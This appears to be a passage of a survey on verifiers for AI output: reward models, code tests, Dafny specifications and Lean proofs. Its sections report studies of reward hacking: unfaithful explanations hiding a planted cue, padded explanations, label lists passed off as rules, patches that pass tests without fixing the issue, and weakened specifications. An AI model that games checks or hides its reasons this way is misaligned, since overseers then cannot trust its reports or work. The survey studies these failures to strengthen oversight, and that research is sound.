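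With 75 proposals, the best soft setting for each kind of simulator error raised safe completion by 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points over ordinary best-of-N, but no single setting worked best for every kind. Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. In one set of recorded decisions, the number of unsafe actions that got through still rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these actions were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have removed them.

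### Penalising unusual candidates

Another remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual candidates, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the features that a reward model computes internally when it reads a reply. The network sees only ordinary replies in training, so it predicts well for those and badly for strange ones. The size of its error becomes a penalty:

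adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

The test used replies from a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
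|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the damage on all three sets, but on the two harder ones it worked better without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model's scores did more harm than good there. On BIG-Bench Hard, taking the highest-scoring of 512 replies gave a correct answer less than 2% of the time.

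Yu and colleagues show a wrong answer to a GSM8K question that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the adjusted score ranked 996th. The answer was long and detailed and did not use the required format for the final answer, so part of the adjustment's benefit may come from favouring replies in the usual format.

That would be a problem for explanations. If a model nearly always gives a respectable reason for its income predictions, a truthful report that it relied on the order of the facts would be unusual, so the penalty would lower the report's rank along with the exploits'.

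### When a reward model selects explanations

The experiments so far selected answers or actions. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how selection by a reward model affects explanations. They gave a model a useful cue, told it not to use the cue, and checked whether its written reasoning disclosed any use of it.

In the Math Book task, the model had to solve a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt included a "math book" of solved problems, one of which was the same problem, but the model was instructed not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model had to choose "he" or "she" (or "his" or "her") to complete a sentence about someone with a stated profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

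A reward model is given the prompt and the reply, but not how the language model arrived at the reply. To test the effect of this, the researchers had a larger model write several versions of a reply to each of 200 maths problems. Correct replies that disclosed using the book scored lower than correct replies that didn't mention it, so the best way to get a high score was to use the book without saying so. When the researchers took the instruction out of the prompt, correct replies scored highly either way.

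They then drew 16 replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model pick the best. The table shows how often the answer was correct or stereotypical, and how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The last two rows come from prompts without the cue.

| Replies | Math Book: correct | Math Book: acknowledged | BiasQA: stereotypical | BiasQA: acknowledged |
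|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 75.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Best of 16 | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| One draw, no cue | 56.4% | 0.1% | 49.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 16, no cue | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

The result is clearer in BiasQA, where selection barely changed the rate of stereotypical answers when the profession was missing but raised it by almost 16 percentage points when the profession was present. Acknowledgements rose by only seven points. In Math Book, selection improved accuracy even without the solution, so much of the rise was real improvement. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0.

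Ferreira and colleagues therefore also looked at individual replies. They counted a reply as unfaithful if it gave the correct or stereotypical answer without acknowledging the cue, and the model gave a different answer once they removed the cue. The share of unfaithful replies among the highest-scoring ones rose steadily with N, in both tasks and with both reward models. A language model judged whether each reply acknowledged the cue. It agreed with the researchers on 95 of 100 Math Book replies but only 79 of 100 in BiasQA, so the BiasQA figures are less certain.

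Training on the scores had similar effects, though not in every case. The researchers sampled ten replies to each question and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. They then measured the share of unfaithful explanations, counting the majority of 16 samples per question. With the larger reward model, the share rose from 27.2% to 33.9% in Math Book and from 14.1% to 25.0% in BiasQA. A smaller reward model from the same family had a similar effect in Math Book, but in BiasQA the share fell to 9.8%.

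### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

To fix this, the researchers gave the reward model some evidence about what had caused the model's answer. They re-ran the model without the cue, and if its answer changed, they added a sentence to the original reply before the reward model scored it. In Math Book the sentence was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model could then mark the reply down for something the reply had left out.

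They tried two rules for when to add the sentence. Under the broad rule, they added it whenever the two answers differed. Under the narrow rule, they added it only when the answer matched the cue with the cue present but not without it. The narrow rule requires knowing which answer the cue points to.

Selecting the best of 16 replies under the narrow rule cut the rate of stereotypical answers from 72.4% to 57.5%, closing 71% of the gap to the 51.5% reached without the cue. In Math Book, it closed 41% of the gap. The broad rule closed 32% and 9% of the gaps, respectively. Adding the sentence to every reply made little difference, so the wording alone was not responsible.

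The improvement came mostly from selecting answers that did not depend on the cue, rather than from more honest explanations. Under the narrow rule, the winning replies acknowledged the cue 1.8% of the time in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA, almost the same as before. Leaving out the cue is less misleading when the answer does not depend on it, but this selection would not help an overseer who wanted the model to report the cue when it mattered.

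In training, the added sentence reduced the share of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with the ordinary reward model. In BiasQA, the broad rule cut the share from 25.0% to 7.5% with the larger reward model. In Math Book, the share fell only slightly under the narrow rule, from 33.9% to 32.5%, and rose to 35.2% under the broad one.

The method depends on knowing which cue to remove, and in these experiments the researchers knew because they had planted it. An overseer could test a suspected reason in the same way, for example by re-running the income model with a different degree and showing the result to whoever scores the replies, but this would not reveal a reason that nobody suspects. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest discarding the replies that their test flags, which would turn the test into a filter, but they did not try this.

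### Training on a check that accepts lists

Best-of-N can only choose among replies the generator already gives, whereas training changes the generator. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. An exploit that began as 1% of replies can become most of them. Even a single draw is then likely to be an exploit, so passing the same check is little evidence of quality.

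*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with explanations of data. A model reads descriptions of trains, each labelled as eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car, while a useless one just lists train0 as eastbound and train1 as westbound. A verifier that checks only whether an answer gives the right labels accepts both, much as a badly written specification can accept a program that does nothing useful.

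They fix this by checking the same answer on a renamed copy of the task. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names too, but the colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it uses the old train names.

The researchers gave 1,000 tasks to a range of models and counted answers that passed the label check but failed on the renamed copy. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, gave four such answers, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found about eight real rules and gave 184 lists, so about 96% of its answers that passed the label check were false positives. Some models presented the list as a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or one of ten other named cars.

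Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased the number of lists it gave, from none at the lowest setting to 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest, although it also found more real rules. The models that had not been through reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers gave no lists. This comparison cannot show that the training was responsible, because the models also differ in other ways and Helff and colleagues had to presume which training methods OpenAI had used for its models.

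A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, for about 500 steps each time, once on the label check and once on the renamed copies. When the model was trained on the label check, its scores on the two checks moved together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher out of 10 on the label check than on the renamed copies. The model trained on the renamed copies showed almost no gap.

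This result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle. Renaming also removes only answers that depend on names. A list that fully described each eastbound train by the colours and shapes of its cars would still pass after renaming, even though it explained nothing.

### Training against checks with known flaws

In most settings nobody can measure how far a check is from the truth, because the truth is unknown. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where it can be computed. A written policy decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can go through them all and find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose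 values fix the decision whatever the other features are, and which would no longer fix it if any feature were removed from the set.

A model then explains a decision in a few sentences. The explanation's true score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, minus small penalties for being too long or stating the wrong decision. Precision here is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites.

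The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this exact score, and trained other copies on seven flawed versions of the score. Before this training, the model's true score on policies it had not seen was 0.731. The table shows the true score afterwards, with two numbers where they ran the training twice. It also shows how often each check ranked the worse of two test explanations higher, counting ties as half an error.

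| Check used in training | Ranking errors | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Do the cited features settle the decision? | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 19% | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 45% | 0.714 |
| Random errors about 15% of features | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| One rule missing from the policy | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some features lumped together | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
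| A language model identifies the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |

One check tests whether the cited features settle the decision. Citing extra features never lowers its score, so the models learned to pad their explanations. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training got a perfect score for citing eight features, five of which were irrelevant. Recall alone has the same weakness and led to the same padding. The explanations did not get longer, so an overseer who watched only their length would have missed the padding.

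Checking only the stated decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so nearly all got the same score. The training algorithm learns from differences in score, and in 137 of the 150 steps there were none.

Scoring errors did little harm when they mostly preserved the ranking. With one rule missing from the policy, the check scored explanations far too low but usually ranked the better one higher, which was enough for training to work.

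The language model did well, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the exact calculation determined which features mattered. The reward models in *Truthful or Fabricated?* did not have that calculation, so the two results do not conflict.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that ranking errors did more damage in checks that scored explanations too high on average than in checks that scored them too low, by a factor of about 2.3 in their original runs. They repeated the work with different software, two base models and several training settings. The check on whether the features settle the decision lowered the true score in all ten new comparisons, and in seven by more than two standard errors. The drops were much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the possible causes they tested accounts for the difference.

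On real, published policies, where minimal reasons tend to be short, the model that had learned to pad got the highest combined score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every relevant feature, which made up for its low precision. An overseer would have had to look at precision separately to notice the padding.

A true score in this setting means that the explanation matches a known policy, not that it gives the model's own reasons. But the test for ranking errors could also be used on explanations of the model's own reasons. It needs no training run, only pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better. Planted cues such as the maths book can supply some of these pairs. If re-running the model without the book changes its answer, an explanation that mentions the model's use of the book should score higher than one that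 doesn't. An overseer can count how often it does before selecting or training on the score.

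## Program tests and specifications as the check

Code is the best everyday case for generating and verifying, because a computer can run each candidate and record what it does. Running a program takes little compute, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the program looks. Tests also sample what the overseer cares about, which is whether the program gives the right output on all inputs. Adding tests therefore checks more of that property, whereas more wage tables would never show whether education was the model's real reason for its income prediction.

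### From many programs to one

Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, set the pattern that later systems follow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes these steps:

1. A language model writes a very large number of programs for one problem, half in Python and half in C++.
2. The system runs each program on the example tests in the problem statement and drops those that fail. This removes about 99% of them, and on about a tenth of problems it removes them all.
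3. A second model writes new inputs. The system runs the surviving programs on these and groups together the programs that give identical outputs. Nobody needs to know the right outputs for this step.
4. The system submits at most ten programs, chosen from different groups, and the contest's hidden tests decide whether they are right.

Grouping avoids wasting submissions on programs that do the same thing, but it doesn't show which group is right, and the size of a group can be a poor guide. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had a model write 5,000 programs for each part of each problem in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants get 50 submissions per problem. Submitting programs at random scored 300 points out of 600. Starting with the largest groups scored the same, probably because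 many programs share the same mistake on problems this hard. The researchers reached 447 points, enough for a gold medal, by having the model compare pairs of programs from different groups and ranking the groups by their wins.

### What a passed test establishes

A passed test establishes that a program gave the expected output on one input. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval in which ChatGPT had to return the elements that two lists share, in ascending order and without repeats. Slightly simplified, it wrote:

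```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The third line sorts the shared elements, but the last line turns them back into a set, and Python's sets don't keep their elements in order.

| Input lists | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
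| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The function passes the first three tests by luck. In the standard version of Python, a set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 happens to come out in ascending order, and none of those tests has a shared element above 7. Another hundred tests with numbers in that range would also have missed the error.

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to catch incorrect programs that pass HumanEval's tests. ChatGPT wrote difficult inputs for each task, a program varied these slightly to produce many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per task from fewer than 10 to 764. Measured success rates across 26 models fell by as much as 19 to 29%, depending on how many attempts were counted. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, and adding inputs can't fix that because the expected outputs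 come from those solutions.

The AlphaCode researchers had found the same weakness in contest problems. They took 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. With the original tests, 62% of these programs were wrong. After the researchers generated more tests and dropped problems that still had too few, 4% were wrong. However, 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest, so many slow programs still passed the new tests.

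A test is worthless as evidence if a bad program would pass it just as easily. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined code changes that projects had accepted from AI agents trying to make software faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code.

### Tests for real software

Later benchmarks use whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a piece of software. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a report of a real issue and writes a patch, a set of edits meant to fix it. The tests for the patch come mostly from the project's own fix.

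In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. He then compared each passing patch with the project's real fix on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 58% over three runs. One patch applied the fix everywhere except inside the two test functions that it had to pass.

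Some of these differences may be harmless, because two good fixes can treat an unusual input differently. In 22% of tasks, though, Sonnet 5.5's code behaved differently from the real fix on an input that the issue described, which is stronger evidence of a wrong fix. The comparison with the real fix was essential because, when Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 any of the real fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

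These figures describe what a model can get past the tests when it tries. To see what gets through in ordinary use, Rajan examined 873 patches from a set used to train a coding model. All had passed their tests, and none exactly matched the known fix. On an input described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong and most of the rest harmless, though no person checked its labels. One of the wrong patches recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. Earlier studies of SWE-bench, which *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews, put the share of wrong patches that pass at 12.75% and 7.8%, using different samples and methods.

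Tests can also reject good work. An audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Many had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to its engineers. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that in SWE-Gym, a training set, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that rejected a reasonable fix. Two AI systems wrote such fixes and ran them to confirm this. When tests require an unstated detail, an overseer who keeps sampling programs until one passes will get whichever one happens to match that detail.

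Repairing a benchmark is slow and incomplete. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible faults in the benchmark. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the repaired tasks and succeeded on 23. Having a model write the missing tests is also risky, since 62% of the new tests in his experiments failed on the project's real fix. A model that judged the repairs reported that seven tasks were fixed, but only one was.

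Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one software projects apply. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. Because maintainers don't always agree, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had once accepted, and they accepted 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

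Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers were therefore judging more than whether the code behaved correctly. The newest model in the study is from 2025, and each model had one attempt without feedback, so the figure may be different now.

### Training on weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak tests limit repeated sampling leaves open what happens when a model trains on those tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks in two ways. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per task from MBPP+ instead.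 He trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time, and kept everything else the same.

Zhang then compared the two models on 292 new tasks, using the extra tests for both. The model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the upper confidence limit of 0.75 points was well below the 1.5 he had set in advance as a meaningful loss. Yet many wrong programs had been rewarded under the weak tests. On tasks where he had already found the tests to be weak, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

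Zhang checked all 2,821 of those programs using written rules and found real errors in 48%. The rest included correct programs that had failed because of faults in the extra tests or time limits.

The wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model was already making the same kinds of mistake. In the train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, by contrast, a model learned to list the answers instead of finding a rule. This is probably because listing works on every puzzle, whereas these tests miss a different mistake on each task, so there was no general trick to learn. Right and wrong programs that pass the same task's tests also earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the wrong ones. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models or longer training might not.

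The experiment also showed how to find weak tests with little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. An overseer could do the same before using tests as a filter.

### Proving that a program meets a specification

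A stronger check replaces the list of tests with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It usually has preconditions, which the input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. A program that finds the largest number in a list could have this specification:

- Precondition: the list is not empty.
- Postcondition: no number in the list is larger than the result.
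- Postcondition: the result is in the list.

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. A successful proof covers even the allowed inputs that a set of tests leaves out. The verifier could not have proved ChatGPT's function correct against a specification that required ascending order.

But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Without the last postcondition above, a program that returned the largest number plus one would pass. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists three ways a model that controls the specification can make its task easier. It can weaken a postcondition in this way, or strengthen the precondition, for example to allow only lists with one number. It can also add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The paper's system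 runs a separate audit for such changes, and the audit overrides the verifier's result.

Models can benefit from weak specifications even when they can't change them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. Its average reward, which included partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify, rose from 0.022 to 0.581 on tasks kept out of training. Tan read the model's programs for the five tasks the training software had logged and found two kinds of shortcut.

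One task's only postcondition was that the result must be at least zero, so the model returned zero and got full reward. In another, the program had to compute the area of a farm after some land was taken away. The specification included a helper function with the formula for the answer, and the model called it.

The program that returns zero is a false positive, because it meets its specification without solving the task. The farm program may well be correct, and it would satisfy someone who only wanted a working program. But the shortcut is a problem for training, because the model earned a reward without having to work out the solution.

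Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution the specification gave away and how hard the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new training run on these, the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new run used different tasks and another output format, so the drop from the earlier run does not measure how much of the earlier reward came from shortcuts.

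A proof can show only that a program meets its specification, so better proofs cannot show that the specification matches what people want. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) therefore leaves it to people to approve the specification. Even their approval may not be final, since *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that in a changing world nobody can generally certify such a match.

### Checking code against its documentation

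A docstring is a short explanation, in plain language, of what a piece of code does, and a wrong one can mislead anyone who relies on it. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks docstrings by comparing three things that should agree: the code, its docstring and its annotations, which are the preconditions and postconditions.

A program has to pass six checks in Clover. In the first, Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 gets the code, the annotations or the docstring and tries to rebuild one of the other two from it. Clover then compares the rebuilt version with the original. The table shows how many of 60 correct textbook programs passed each check on a single try.

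| Check | How Clover decides | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Code meets annotations | Dafny proof | 100% |
| Rebuild code from annotations | Same outputs on five inputs | 88% |
| Rebuild annotations from docstring | Dafny proves them equivalent | 85% |
| Rebuild docstring from annotations | GPT-4 compares the meanings | 100% |
| Rebuild code from docstring | Same outputs on five inputs | 82% |
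| Rebuild docstring from code | GPT-4 compares the meanings | 97% |

Rebuilding the code from the annotations guards against weak specifications. If the annotations require only that the result be at least zero, GPT-4 cannot work out what the original program did.

Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, and 52 when each check could pass on any of ten tries. Most failures happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny code. The researchers also made four wrong versions of each program, such as one with a weakened postcondition, all designed so that the code still met its annotations. Dafny alone would have accepted all 240, but Clover rejected every one, even with ten tries.

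The checks that compare docstrings were the weakest, because GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information. When the researchers weakened the docstring and annotations together, rebuilding the docstring from the annotations caught only 4 of 60 wrong versions with ten tries, but all 60 failed at least one other check.

Clover also worked as a filter on sampled programs. GPT-4 wrote code and annotations from the docstrings alone, 20 times for each of the 60 tasks, and at least one attempt was correct for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct program for 39 tasks and never accepted a wrong one. The results are good, but they come from short textbook programs and a 2023 model.

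### Agreement and shared authorship

Sun and colleagues did not test programs in which the code, docstring and annotations were all wrong in the same way. If someone asks for the largest number in a list and all three describe the smallest, Clover would probably accept them because they agree. So at least one of the three has to come from the person who wanted the program, or from someone who knows what that person wanted.

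Even a careful docstring may not be enough to catch a misunderstanding if the same model writes and checks the code. Suppose a user asks for "the largest number, ignoring duplicates". For the list 5, 5, 3, the answer is 5 if repeats count once, or 3 if repeated numbers are excluded. A model that writes code and annotations for the first meaning will probably use that meaning again when it rebuilds them from the docstring. All six of Clover's checks then pass, even if the user meant the second. Clover requires docstrings precise enough to rule out this ambiguity, but ordinary requests often aren't that precise.

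The proof that the code meets its annotations doesn't have this weakness, because Dafny doesn't use the docstring. The risk is in translating between plain language and code. In the sampling test, GPT-4 both wrote the programs and helped check them, and no incorrect program passed. But people had written the docstrings, and the tasks left little room for misunderstanding.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) later applied this kind of comparison to real repositories. It checks whether a task's description and its tests can both be right. One AI agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. A third connects the two and looks for a conflict. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can then certify any conflict the agent finds.

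Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most certificates, for 51.1% of the tasks. With SpecGuard, it wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of cases, compared with 39.8% when it just read the task and gave a verdict. But SpecGuard gave no verdict in about a third of cases, and it raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks, 6.0% compared with 2.3%.

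Like Dafny's proofs, the certificates can be valid even when the task has been translated incorrectly. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of them by hand and found that 52 faithfully represented the task, while the other eight proved a conflict between flawed translations. The agent that writes the specification can't see the tests, so it can't copy mistakes from them. But the same model is used for all three roles, so it could still misread the description and the tests in the same way.

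SpecGuard also checks only for contradictions, so it would not detect tests that are too weak. The three tests that ChatGPT's function passed are consistent with the task, but they are weak because the two lists never share a number above 7.

Agreement between a docstring and its code can show that the docstring correctly describes what the code does, provided that something other than its author's own reading confirms the match, such as a proof or a run on new inputs. It doesn't show why the model wrote the code that way. The patch that recognised the test's random numbers could have had an accurate docstring describing the stored table, and readers still wouldn't know whether the model had meant to cheat or had misunderstood the task.

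## Formal proof as the check

The proofs in the previous section were about programs. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs in mathematics generally. Someone writes a claim in a formal language, a person or a model supplies a proof, and a program checks every inference in it. A proof assistant comes closer than any other verifier to having no false positives, so nearly all of the remaining risk lies in translating between ordinary language and the formal one.

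### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem, which states that if a > b and b > c, then a > c:

```lean
theorem transitivity (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c) : a > c :=
  lt_trans q p
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces three real numbers, names the assumptions p (a > b) and q (b > c), and ends with the conclusion. The second line is the proof. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type. In most programming languages, a type is something like "whole number", and 7 is a term of it. In Lean, "a > b" is also a type, and p is a term of it, so p is a proof that a > b.

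The theorem lt_trans in Lean's library works like a function. Given a proof that x < y and a proof that y < z, it returns a proof that x < z. A small program called the kernel checks that the pieces fit. Here q proves c < b and p proves b < a, so the whole term proves c < a, which is what a > c means. If the proof had been "lt_trans p q", the two middle numbers would not have matched, and the kernel would have rejected it. A long proof has far more pieces, but the kernel checks each of them in the same mechanical way.

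People seldom write these terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that search for a suitable term, or they ask a language model. The search can guess, reason badly or fail a million times, because the kernel still checks whatever term it finally produces. For the property "this formal statement follows from the axioms", the false positive rate f in the precision formula is practically zero, so a first-pass filter can run without limit. Jana and colleagues report that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days and six billion tokens of model output. Nobody has to read that output to know that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians did supply the formal statements to be proved.

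A rejection is much weaker evidence. The kernel rejects a proof with one bad step even if the theorem is true, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false. Showing that requires a proof of its negation.

### What has to be trusted

The kernel is small so that experts can inspect it, but the software around it also matters. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Another command, native_decide, proves a claim by compiling a program and running it, so anyone who uses it has to trust the whole compiler. Known bugs there have produced proofs of "False", from which anything follows.

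Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if a file declares a claim as an axiom, a model can "prove" the claim by citing it. The placeholder "sorry", which people write where a proof is missing, has the same effect. Careful overseers can rule this problem out, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and a tool called comparator rejects proofs that use axioms outside a conservative set.

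Definitions are harder to rule out because they can be legitimate and still surprise people. Lean's functions must return a value for every input. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A theorem about n − 1 may therefore mean something unexpected when n is 0.

Finally, the reader has to trust that the formal statement matches the original theorem. Jana and colleagues list four properties that a formalised proof should have: the kernel accepts it, it contains no placeholders, its statement means exactly the same as the original theorem, and its argument follows the original proof. Lean certifies the first two, but the other two need a judge to compare the formal text with the ordinary one.

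### When the formal statement means something else

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit covered 13 versions of these collections, because other people had copied and altered them, with about 10,000 problems in total, many of them duplicates. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example that a denominator might be zero, and some are harmless. But 398 come with a machine-checkable certificate that something is wrong. Of these, 199 involve an improper axiom or placeholder, all in the ProverBench collection, and another 79 involve a statement for which the checkers found a counterexample.

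Finding other faults requires understanding the problem. One exercise asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for mismatches like this in 92 problems with known labels. It found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous when it makes the statement too weak than when it makes it impossible to prove, because the kernel will accept a proof of something easier than the problem. With an unprovable statement, an overseer loses only an answer. The researchers gave two proving models 20 statements that were impossible to prove because of mistakes, and the models solved none. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. The danger from weak statements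 grows if a system translates a problem in several ways and returns the first version it can prove, since it will tend to return an easy one. Something similar happened with problem 124 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until it found a trivial proof.

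*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models write both the statement and the proof. For each of 178 advanced problems, experts settled on the right formal statement and split it into simpler consequences, called shadows. If the theorem is that A implies both B and C, the shadows are "A implies B" and "A implies C". Lean then checks that the model's theorem implies every shadow, and that the shadows together imply the model's theorem. A version that left out C would fail the first check, and one with an extra claim would fail the second.

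The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the shadow checks for only 11.2%. So about 18% of the code that compiled stated and proved the intended theorem. The shadow checks agreed with expert judgements in 98.8% of cases. But they need a correct formal statement to start from, so they can test a translator but cannot check the translation of a theorem that nobody has yet formalised correctly.

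Systems are improving quickly. On a different set of research-level theorems, Claude Code gave a semantically correct formalisation in at least one of four attempts for 41.9% of the theorems, and Jana and colleagues' system raised that share to 79.8%. This measures coverage, so someone still has to pick out the correct attempt.

Sometimes the original question has no settled meaning to translate. Erdős problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Without further conditions, the question has easy answers that Erdős can hardly have wanted, and the website's wording left his intention unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of the problem, which Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Mathematicians on the site's forum discussed which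 reading was right and decided that the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of that too.

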